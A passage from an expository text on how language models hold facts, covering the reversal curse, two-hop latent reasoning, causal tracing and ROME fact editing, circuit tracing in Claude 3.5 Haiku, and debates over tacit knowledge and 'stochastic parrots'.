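### Why predicting the next token works in one direction

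Suppose the corpus contains "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the model reaches the description, the loss is

$$-\log P(\text{description} \mid \text{name})$$

and training changes the weights to make the description more probable after the name. The reverse question depends on $P(\text{name} \mid \text{description})$ in a different string of words, one in which the description comes first. Nothing in the loss refers to that string. The change to the weights could in principle affect both, but training doesn't reward it for doing so. Berglund and colleagues offer this only as a sketch of an explanation.

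The information needed for the reverse answer is nevertheless in the weights. By Bayes' rule, the best name for a given description is the one that maximises

$$P(\text{name}) \times P(\text{description} \mid \text{name})$$

and a model trained in the forward direction can calculate both factors. A program could go through all the names, have the model compute how probable the description is after each, and pick the winner. With 30 celebrities this should find many of the right names. But a model answering a question doesn't carry out this search. It computes the probability of the name after the description directly, and training has left that probability where it was.

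The same models reverse a sentence easily if it is in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put the statement before the question, every size of GPT-3 from 350 million weights up got between 97% and 100% right. The name is then in the text the model is processing, so the model only has to copy it. Pretraining rewards this kind of copying because writers often put a person's name before a description in one sentence and after it in another. For example, an article might call Valentina Tereshkova the first woman in space and later begin a sentence with "As the first woman in space".

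### What repairs the reversal curse?

More text helps only with facts that somebody has written down in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that even trillions of tokens won't include enough such facts, because most things are rarely mentioned. They train on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping names intact, and report much better results on reversed questions.

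A different training task can also help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained partly by filling in blanks, answered about 80% of reversed questions correctly, while Llama answered none correctly. Filling in a blank sometimes means predicting a name from the description after it, and Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) confirmed in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that this is what makes the difference. A model trained to fill in blanks got 86.4% of the reversed questions about the invented celebrities right, but it got none right when the researchers never blanked out the name during training.

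The successful models showed no sign of having formed one representation of a fact that works in both directions. Their representations of a fact and its reverse were no closer together than those of facts with much less in common, and a simple classifier couldn't reliably pick out the step from a fact to its reverse. The models seem to have learned "A is B" and "B is A" as two facts, where a person would say there is one. The classifier could detect only simple (linear) patterns, so it may have missed a more complicated connection.

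Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, changed the training text instead. Gemini 1.5 Flash handled the reversals almost perfectly when it had the celebrity sentences in its prompt, but scored close to zero after training on the same sentences. The researchers then had a language model write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the sentences, and added these to the training text. Although the additions only made explicit what already followed from the original sentences, the score after training rose to roughly the level the model had reached with the sentences in its prompt.

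Lampinen and colleagues found their most interesting exception with a larger set of facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects. They replaced the real words with nonsense ones, so that "gruds are a type of abmes" stood for "dogs are a type of mammals". Models trained on these facts in the ordinary way got some reversals right. The researchers suggest that the other sentences helped. If a model is trained on the facts that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it can get from eagles to birds by association, without reversing anything. Real corpora are full of such connections, so the zero scores on isolated facts probably exaggerate how badly models do with ordinary knowledge. But when the training text gave only the larger category that a category belonged to, and no other facts about it, the models still did poorly at working out what followed, and even putting the text in the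 prompt helped little.

### Two facts from two documents

Some questions require a model to join two facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this with invented couples in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. One training document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model is then asked in which city Russ's spouse was born.

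The researchers invented 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-step question and its answer, to show the models what to do. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two smaller open models on the remaining 243. All four could recall the separate facts, and they did well when they could write "The person Russ is married to, Hay" before naming the city. When they had to name the city immediately, they did no better than chance.

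The failure at least partly disappeared under other conditions. Llama 3 8B could answer some questions immediately if both facts had been in the same training document, if both were in the prompt, or if only one of them was invented. To test the last condition, Balesni and colleagues trained it on sentences such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and asked about the language's creator or release year, which it had learned in pretraining. It answered about 20% of the questions correctly. It knew only about 65% of the facts about the real languages, countries and so on, so this was roughly a third of the score it could have reached by combining the facts perfectly.

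The researchers tentatively suggest that the model learns "Hay" in two separate roles, as the answer to a question about Russ in one document and as the starting point for a question about a birthplace in the other. To answer without first writing "Hay" down, the network has to use its internal result from the first step as the input for the second, and training on separate documents never requires this. Writing "Hay" down turns the result into an ordinary input. This doesn't explain why one familiar fact makes such a difference, which surprised Balesni and colleagues. They mention that other researchers have traced both genuine two-step recall and shortcuts inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

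When a model correctly answers a question that links real facts, it is hard to tell whether it combined the facts or took a shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give an example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*: which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born? A model may answer "United States" because Johansson's name and the country often appear together, without working out the year. They therefore exclude questions whose starting point (here, Johansson) and answer might have appeared together in training.

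Newer models do better. In January 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published results on questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and few web pages are likely to mention the two together. Written reasoning would make such questions easy. Without it, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and did better than the newer Opus 4.5. So the chance-level scores of 2024 don't reflect a fixed limit of language models. But these questions used facts that the models knew from pretraining, so the results don't show whether the same models could join two facts that each appeared in only one document.

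### A city that no document names

Models can also infer a fact that no single training document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a model on documents that gave the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model could then name the city as Paris and used this fact to answer other questions about it, without written reasoning or any of the documents in its prompt. In other experiments, models trained on individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained on input-output pairs could define the function connecting them.

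The training loss may explain why a model can work out Paris from scattered distances but not the birthplace of Russ's spouse from two plain sentences. If the weights treat the unnamed city as Paris, each distance becomes easier to predict, so training reinforces the inference while the model is still learning the documents. Connecting Russ with Showing doesn't make anything in the documents about Russ and Hay easier to predict. The same is true of reversals. On this view, a model in pretraining draws a conclusion from the text when doing so helps it predict more of the text, and mostly doesn't otherwise.

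This also makes the results less contradictory. A model may know something its corpus never states and yet not know something that follows from a single sentence in it. The success with Paris is good evidence that models retain more than strings of words, though the method was unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated patterns.

### Is the content missing or just hard to reach?

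One could object that the model with the fixed biographies knew where Anya worked but had trouble retrieving it. Someone asked for the fifth line of a song may have to sing it from the beginning, and nobody concludes that they don't know the song. A language model can do something similar. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could give the Bible verse before a quoted one by writing down the quoted verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. The sentences in *Pride and Prejudice* have no such numbers, and when given one of them, GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8%.

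This objection is right that wording stored in the weights can be useful even if the model can't answer questions about it directly. Once the model recites a passage, the passage is in its context, and models are good at answering questions about text in their context. But reciting the passage helps only because the model can use the text. The person who memorized a Spanish encyclopedia without learning Spanish can recite the entry on Burundi and still can't say where Burundi is. Both the person and the model have the wording stored, so something else must explain the difference.

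Storing the wording of a text isn't enough for knowing its content, so the third step of the affirmative argument needs something more. This doesn't show that models never know the content. The same network, trained on the same details about the same people, answered 9.7% or 96.6% of the questions depending on how the text presented those details. A model trained on the web can probably recall a fact from many different prompts if thousands of pages state it in different words. It may recall the content of an isolated page only when someone gives it the start of the right sentence.

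### Can people say the alphabet backwards?

Most people find it much harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, and the same is true of poems and phone numbers. Berglund and colleagues cite psychological research on this. If people know things that they can recall in only one direction, then one-way recall in a language model doesn't prove that it knows nothing.

That seems correct, but the alphabet is a poor comparison for "A is B" because it is a sequence that states nothing, so knowing it just means knowing the wording. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can normally also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as stark as the one in their models. People who can't recall a name usually still find it more familiar than a random one when they hear it, whereas the models gave the right name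 no higher probability than a random one.

The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, since nobody gave them the same test. A volunteer who read thirty sentences about invented celebrities, always with the name first, might also do badly when asked for the names a week later. Allen-Zhu and Li used Chinese idioms and poems in one of their tests of GPT-4 because Chinese school leavers supposedly find them easy to recall in both directions, but they don't report testing any.

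People also think and talk about what they learn. Somebody who hears about a film director may picture the film, wonder whether they have seen it, and mention it to a friend, naming the film before the director. Lampinen and colleagues' method does some of this for the model by writing out the consequences of a text before training on it, and the model then mostly succeeds at reversals. Part of the human advantage may therefore come from what people do with a sentence when they learn it, rather than from a better way of storing it.

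## How are facts from the text held inside a model?

In the biography experiments, varied text led the models to attach a person's details to their name. Other researchers have traced what models trained on ordinary text compute when they process a name, and have changed individual facts by altering the weights. Most of this work uses short prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and two old open-weight models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion).

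### What each layer adds

Current language models are mostly transformers, a design from 2017. Each layer $\ell$ of a transformer adds two things to the vector $x_i$ of token $i$:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Information flows only forwards through the text, so the vector at "Tower" can reflect "Eiffel" but not "is in".

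The feed-forward networks hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed treating each one as a memory made of pairs of keys and values:

$$m = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The network compares the token's vector $x$ with each key $k_i$. The better the match, the more of the value $v_i$ it adds. (The function $f$ typically turns negative matches into zero.)

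To find out what the keys respond to, the researchers took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and picked 160 of its 65,536 keys at random. For each key, they collected the 25 training passages that matched it best, and graduate students looked for patterns in them, finding at least one for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in the thirteenth to text ending with a range of times, and one in the sixteenth to text about TV shows. In the upper layers, the values also tended to favour words that come after the pattern. For example, one key responded to text like "when bees and wasps resemble", and its value favoured "each".

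This has only a limited resemblance to an n-gram table. Even in the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the next token of the example that most strongly activated its key at most about 3.5% of the time (chance would be 0.0004%). A token typically activates hundreds of the 4,096 pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token wasn't the top-ranked token of any single pair. The prediction comes from the combination of active pairs, so even if the weights contain a fact, there may be no single entry for it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents retrieval from a memory as one interpretation of these layers.

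### From "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J recall a fact. For each model, they took about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly and switched off parts of the network to see what the answer depended on. In their account, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" in three steps.

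The early layers first add information about the subject to the vector at "Tower", the last token of the name. The researchers checked this by converting such vectors into words, as the model does after its last layer. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top words included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the higher layers, nearly half of a subject's top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward networks reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. For the Eiffel Tower, we would expect the words to include "Paris", along with others irrelevant to this prompt.

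Next, attention carries information from "is in" to the end of the prompt, so the final vector roughly encodes that the answer should be a location. Blocking the final token from attending to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%.

In the upper layers, attention then extracts the requested detail from the subject's vector. Blocking the path from the subject to the final token in those layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, attention in at least one layer added to the final token a vector whose top word was the answer. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention doesn't simply copy that vector's top word.

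The attention weights also seem to hold part of the fact. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, an attention component had weights that linked the subject directly to the answer. The Eiffel Tower's location may therefore depend on several feed-forward networks and on the attention that reads out their results. The method has limits, since converting a vector into words is only approximate, especially in the early layers, and almost a third of GPT-2's prompts didn't show the attention step.

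This account fits the failures in the biography experiments. If a name by itself never helps predict an employer during training, then training doesn't push the layers to add the employer at the name. The account may also explain why recall works in one direction. When a prompt begins with "Paris", the layers add information about Paris, and the model doesn't use the information they would have added at "Eiffel Tower".

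A model's internal activity also differs depending on whether it recalls an answer from its weights or copies it from the prompt. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell the two apart in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and the best probes scored up to 0.96 out of 1. The probes could have succeeded partly by detecting familiar names, because the models already knew every name they had to recall and failed to recall the names they had to copy. But the probes also worked on another team's prompts that contradicted what the model had stored, where familiarity alone would help less.

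### Finding a fact by damaging it

Causal tracing, a method from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looks for the vectors that matter most to an answer. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the model predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer. The third repeats the damaged run but restores one internal vector to its value from the normal run. The effect of that vector is

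$$P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one vector restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only feed-forward output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention output recovered 1.6.

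Restoring a vector just before the answer also helps, as expected, because the model has nearly finished its computation by then. The effect at the subject's name is more informative because the model hasn't yet processed the question at that point. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

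### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

If a feed-forward network works as a memory, it should be possible to write a new entry into it. Meng and colleagues developed a method for this called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they first compute a key that represents the tower. They put short random texts in front of the name, run the model, and average the activity inside one feed-forward network at the name's last token. They then search for a value $v_*$ that would make "Rome" probable if it replaced the network's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

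The last step changes the matrix $W$ that turns keys into values:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by the tower's key $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as intended. The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in Wikipedia text, and the formula uses it to change the outputs for those keys as little as possible. The output for a key very similar to the tower's will still receive part of the change.

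Meng and colleagues tested the method on thousands of false statements. For the edited statement and its paraphrases, they counted how often the new, false answer was more probable than the true one. For similar subjects that should have stayed the same, they counted how often the true answer was still more probable:

| Test | GPT-2 XL before | GPT-2 XL after | GPT-J before | GPT-J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
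| Edited statement: false answer wins | 22.2% | 100.0% | 16.3% | 99.9% |
| Paraphrases: false answer wins | 24.7% | 96.4% | 18.6% | 99.1% |
| Similar subjects: true answer wins | 78.1% | 75.4% | 83.0% | 78.9% |

This is a fairly lenient test, because the false answer only has to be more probable than the true one, and a third answer might be more probable than either. But the edit clearly did more than add one sentence. For comparison, ordinary further training on the same statements also changed the answers for many similar subjects. In GPT-2 XL, the true answer stayed more probable than the false one for only 40.4% of the similar subjects.

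The project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* states that "Knowing differs from saying". After an edit to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also did so when prompted about travelling there from Berlin, and it suggested places in Rome when asked about nearby sights. Editing the attention near the end of the computation instead could change the answer to the original prompt, but the change did not carry over to paraphrases at all.

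Some other changes look less like knowledge. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, it wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. These claims fit the edit, but nothing in the edit or the corpus supports them. The edits also work in only one direction. Changing the city of the Space Needle doesn't change which landmark the model gives for Seattle; that takes a second edit.

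Editing a fact in a model also often fails to update the facts that follow from it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) tested this on about 5,000 edits. If an edit changes who a boy's father is, the model's answer about his siblings should change too. The editing methods tested, including ROME, did not update such answers consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. The hand-picked examples on the project page show that an edit can spread to related answers, but the benchmark is better evidence of how often it does.

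### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as confirmation that the middle layers store facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Causal tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit, but editing the usual layers worked anyway. ROME succeeded almost perfectly at layer 6 and averaged scores above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last.

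The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing result for the particular fact raised this to only 94.8%. For most layers, there was almost no relationship between where tracing located a fact and how well edits at that layer worked. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there.

One possible reason is that every layer adds to the same running vector. An edit could then add "Rome" strongly enough to outweigh "Paris" no matter which layers supply "Paris". If so, a successful edit shows how later layers use the subject's vector, but not where the original fact was stored. Hase and colleagues say only that causal tracing doesn't tell you where to edit, and they don't reject it as a way of studying storage.

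The location may also depend on the kind of model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, the early feed-forward networks mattered most, as expected. In Alibaba's Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the early attention layers mattered more. However, severing those attention layers had little effect on recall in one test. The researchers argue that this test didn't suppress attention properly, and they rely instead on one that blocks its output entirely. The Qwen result is therefore less secure than the GPT result.

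Researchers still use ROME, but often as a standard tool on old models. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tries to edit moral judgements, ran its main experiments on GPT-2 XL and a smaller experiment on Llama 2 7B. It used an editing library's default layer without running causal tracing, which is reasonable given what Hase and colleagues found. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) points out that the unusual mathematical form of ROME's change to the weights can reveal which layer was edited. An edit is therefore an artificial addition to the weights, and may not resemble the way pretraining stores a fact. It is also unclear how far these results apply to the largest current models, because the weights of most of them are secret.

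### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks. The substitute is made up of millions of units, called features, that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They then drew a graph of which features influenced which others.

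In this graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" probable. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model went through an intermediate step about Texas, even though it never wrote the word. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut contributed to the same answer. A model can therefore combine two facts and rely on an association between two words at the same time.

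The same study found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that mark a name as familiar. Other features, active by default, make the model more likely to say that it can't answer. When the prompt contains a well-known name, such as Michael Jordan, the familiarity features suppress the default ones and the model answers. The model normally declines to say which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, but when the researchers activated the familiarity features, it answered that he plays chess. This suggests how some false answers arise, since a name may activate the familiarity features even when the model hasn't stored the particular fact. For example, when asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he hadn't written.

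The researchers report that their graphs gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper presents the successes. The substitute model doesn't fully reproduce the original, and the graphs don't explain why attention focuses on some tokens rather than others. Experiments such as the swap to California make particular conclusions more convincing, but we can't assume that the model handles most questions so neatly.

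### Answers a model can pick out but doesn't give

If a fact can be inside the network without reaching the output, a test that looks only at answers will underestimate what the model has stored. Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this gap in *Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs*. For each question they collected correct and incorrect answers and gave every answer a score $S$. The model's knowledge of the fact is then the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

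$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(\text{correct}) > S(\text{incorrect})}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Suppose a question has two correct answers and three incorrect ones, which makes six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. If the model scores the correct answer higher in five of them, $K$ is 5/6. If it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, $K$ is 1, even if it would never have produced a correct answer by itself.

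How much a model appears to know depends on where the scores for its answers come from. The researchers compared external scores, such as the probability the model gives to an answer, with an internal score from a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the model's vectors. If the probe ranks the answers better, they call the difference hidden knowledge. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found that, by this measure, the models held on average about 40% more knowledge internally than they expressed. In extreme cases, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the others, but the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

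The knowledge may be in the probe rather than the model. The researchers trained the probe on answers labelled as correct or incorrect, and this could have taught it what kinds of answer tend to be right. But it had to rank answers to questions outside its training using only the model's vectors, so those vectors must contain something that helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is less clear that the model can use this information. If only the probe can use it, it wouldn't count as knowledge on Stalnaker's account, even though it shows that the weights hold more information from the corpus than the model's answers reveal.

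### Is a stored association tacit knowledge?

The philosopher Martin Davies described tacit knowledge in 1990 as falling between having a rule written down and merely behaving as if one followed it. Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, and explains it with a toy network that answers "Paris" or "Berlin" to questions about tourist attractions. The network could get every answer right by storing the answer to each question separately, or by using one internal mechanism for all questions about the Eiffel Tower and another for all questions about the Brandenburg Gate. It would have tacit knowledge of where the attractions are only if it used these shared mechanisms.

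Davies sets three conditions. The first, semantic description, requires the system's inputs and outputs to represent something. Budding thinks language models meet it because their inputs and outputs are words. The second and most important, causal systematicity, requires inputs about the same fact to lead to their outputs through a common internal cause, as in the network with shared mechanisms. Block's conversation machine would fail this condition because changing one recording would not affect the others. The third, syntactic structure, requires inputs about the same fact to share some property that sends them to the common cause.

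Davies thought neural networks would fail the condition of syntactic structure. They represent a word as a pattern spread over many units, and the pattern can change with the context. "Coffee" may have one pattern in "drinking coffee" and another in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have nothing in common, they need not engage the same mechanism.

Budding replies that the patterns don't have to be identical. Language models give words with similar meanings similar vectors, and this may be enough for the model to process them in the same way. She relies mainly on the embedding layer, which converts tokens into vectors at the start. For repeated names, the argument is stronger than she suggests, because in GPT-style models the embedding of "Tower" is the same in every sentence, apart from information about its position. The argument is weaker for different descriptions of the same thing,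 because the initial vectors contain relatively little about a subject's attributes, as Geva and colleagues found in 2023. The later layers must therefore do most of the linking between "the Eiffel Tower" and "the tower built for the 1889 World's Fair".

Budding's main evidence for causal systematicity is the work of Meng and colleagues. If one mechanism handles all questions about where the tower is, changing it should change all the answers and leave other facts alone. The edits come close to this pattern. They lowered the scores for similar subjects by only about three to four percentage points. Budding counts these scores against the models because they are well short of 100%, but they were also well short before editing.

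But the paraphrases in this test always kept the subject's exact name. The high scores therefore show a common cause only for different ways of asking about "the Eiffel Tower", not for everything that concerns the fact. The edit has no effect on questions that approach the same fact from the other direction. Budding also acknowledges that Hase and colleagues' result makes it doubtful that causal tracing finds the right mechanism, and that a common cause may be spread over several layers. She calls the evidence compelling but preliminary, which seems fair for the narrower claim about rewordings.

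### Can there be knowledge without concepts?

One objection is that tacit knowledge isn't really knowledge. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France seems to require concepts of France and of a capital. Tacit states may not involve any concepts, as when people form grammatical sentences by rules they couldn't state or even understand. The philosopher Gareth Evans also pointed out that people use tacit rules only for particular tasks, such as forming sentences, whereas they can use a belief for almost anything. Budding mentions these objections but sets them aside, because she is interested in whether tacit knowledge explains what models do.

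The comparison with grammar doesn't fully fit the Eiffel Tower example. A rule of grammar affects only how somebody forms and understands sentences, while the edited location also changed what the model wrote about travel and nearby sights, which is closer to how a belief works. But a person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would normally also list it among Rome's landmarks, and an edited model often wouldn't. In their range of use, stored associations seem to fall somewhere between a rule of grammar and an ordinary belief. Editing experiments can't settle the separate question of whether a system trained only on text can have a concept of France at all.

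Another, simpler reason why tacit knowledge isn't knowledge of facts is that Davies's conditions don't require the stored association to be true. They concern how a system gets from inputs to outputs. After a successful edit, the model meets them for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" about as well as it did for Paris, so meeting them shows at most that the model has the content of a statement.

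## Is it accurate to say that language models only repeat their training text?

After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it suggested Roman sights near the tower, an answer it can hardly have copied from its training text. Even so, many people call language models "stochastic parrots" and take the phrase to mean that the models only repeat their training text.

### What did "stochastic parrot" mean?

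The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Much of the paper is about harms, such as models spreading prejudices they pick up from the web. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", guided by probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". Bender and her co-authors argue that readers overlook this because they automatically look for an intention behind any text in a language they know.

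In an interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender recalls feeling "on thin ice" with this part of the paper, because in late 2020 most language models were parts of other systems, such as transcription software, and few people used them to generate text. She explains that "stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, so the models parrot their training text "but not verbatim". She thinks the noun "parrot" has misled people, since real parrots undoubtedly have some kind of inner life, and she prefers the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding. People now use "stochastic parrot" as an insult against models and each other.

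People who call a model a stochastic parrot may be making any of four claims:

1. It copies passages from its training text.
2. It only recombines pieces of that text.
3. It adds no content that the text didn't already have.
4. It attaches no meaning to its output.

The 2021 paper makes the claims about recombination and meaning. Its only claim about copying is that users can get some memorized information out of models. Three of the four claims can be tested, but comparing the output with the corpus won't settle the claim about meaning, because it depends on what meaning requires, such as contact with the world or an intention to communicate.

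A program can produce new statements just by recombining its training text. If it were trained on the fourteen-token corpus about the cat and the dog, it could combine "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog sat on the rug" into "the cat sat on the rug". Every run of four words in this sentence appears in the corpus, but the corpus never states that the cat sat on the rug. Producing new statements this way is easy, but making them correct is much harder, so the claim that models add no content is only interesting if it means that they add nothing correct or useful.

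### How much ordinary output matches the corpus?

Researchers trying to extract memorized text from language models have recovered whole books. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) instead measured copying in text that a model generated without a prompt. They had Pythia 12B, an open model, write 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each, then searched its entire training corpus of 334 billion tokens for every run of words in those documents.

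Some overlap is inevitable, because people also reuse common phrases, so the researchers needed human writing for comparison. They first tried documents that Pythia's developers had held back from training, but a quarter of these shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the corpus, and 2.4% were in it from beginning to end. They therefore used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the corpus was collected. The table gives the share of runs that appear nowhere in the corpus:

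| Length of run | Pythia 12B | New human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

About 7% of the ten-token runs in Pythia's text appeared in the corpus, compared with 2% in the human text, so most of Pythia's runs of that length were new. For each token, the researchers also measured the longest run ending there that the corpus contained. These runs averaged 6.2 tokens for Pythia and 4.7 for the human text, and the longest was 376 tokens for Pythia and 66 for the human text. Many of the copied passages were software licences and standard computer code, including a run of 64 tokens that appears 45,000 times in the corpus.

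Pythia copies some passages from its training text, but most of its ordinary output is not copied. How much a model copies depends on how the software picks tokens. When Merrill and colleagues made the choice of tokens less random by lowering the temperature to 0.5, the share of ten-token runs that were new fell from 93% to 71%. With one search method that looks for the most probable text overall, the model always wrote the same document, which contained 408 consecutive tokens from the corpus. Larger Pythia models also copied more than smaller ones. Pythia 12B is a small base model by current standards, so these figures may not apply to today's assistants.

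New text isn't necessarily good. Merrill and colleagues point out that a model that writes "n-gram" four times in a row has produced a new run of tokens. This may partly explain why Pythia wrote more new pairs of tokens than people did.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) adapts infini-gram, which some of the same researchers had built earlier, to trace the output of assistants. It compares a response with 4.6 trillion tokens of training text, including the examples from later training, and finds the longest matching runs within each sentence. It shows only the most distinctive matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response, so it doesn't measure how much of a typical response is copied. In a story in the style of Tolkien, it matched "I'm going on an adventure" with a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. In a correct solution to a competition problem about a lottery, it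 matched one step word for word with the later training data. That step calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. Many textbooks contain it, and the solver still has to work out where it is needed.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an example in which the tool breaks up a short biography of Celine Dion. One match ends with "she won the 1988" and the next begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". If these are the longest matches, the model joined two pieces of text that don't appear together in the corpus in those words. The resulting sentence is true, which would rarely happen if the model joined pieces at random. The review describes the tool as identifying "memorised content", but this goes too far because many of these phrases would appear in any biography of a singer. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that a matching document may not have caused the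 output.

### Which documents does an answer depend on?

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate causes in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one training document $d$ had counted slightly more:

$$\text{influence}(d) \approx -\nabla \log P(\text{answer})^T\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

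Here $L(d)$ is the loss on the document, each $\nabla$ gives the effect of small changes to the weights, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A document has a positive influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more probable, even if the document shares no words with the answer.

The researchers applied this to 5 million pretraining documents and two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Forty questions asked for facts, and forty required simple mathematical reasoning, such as finding the slope of a line. The researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer to each question. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 37% with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, they found it for about 7% with the smaller model and none with the larger one.

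Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to slope questions with different numbers. Many of these documents explained how to find a slope or contained code for it. The models also seemed to depend less on any individual document for reasoning than for facts. A model may be doing something close to repeating a document when it answers a factual question, but it seems to find a slope by applying a method learned from many documents to numbers that none of them contain.

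The 5 million documents are a small part of the pretraining data, so some of the missing answers may be in documents the researchers didn't examine. Influence functions also give only approximate results for networks of this size. But the difference between facts and reasoning is large, and these limitations apply to both kinds of question.

### A board that the training text never describes

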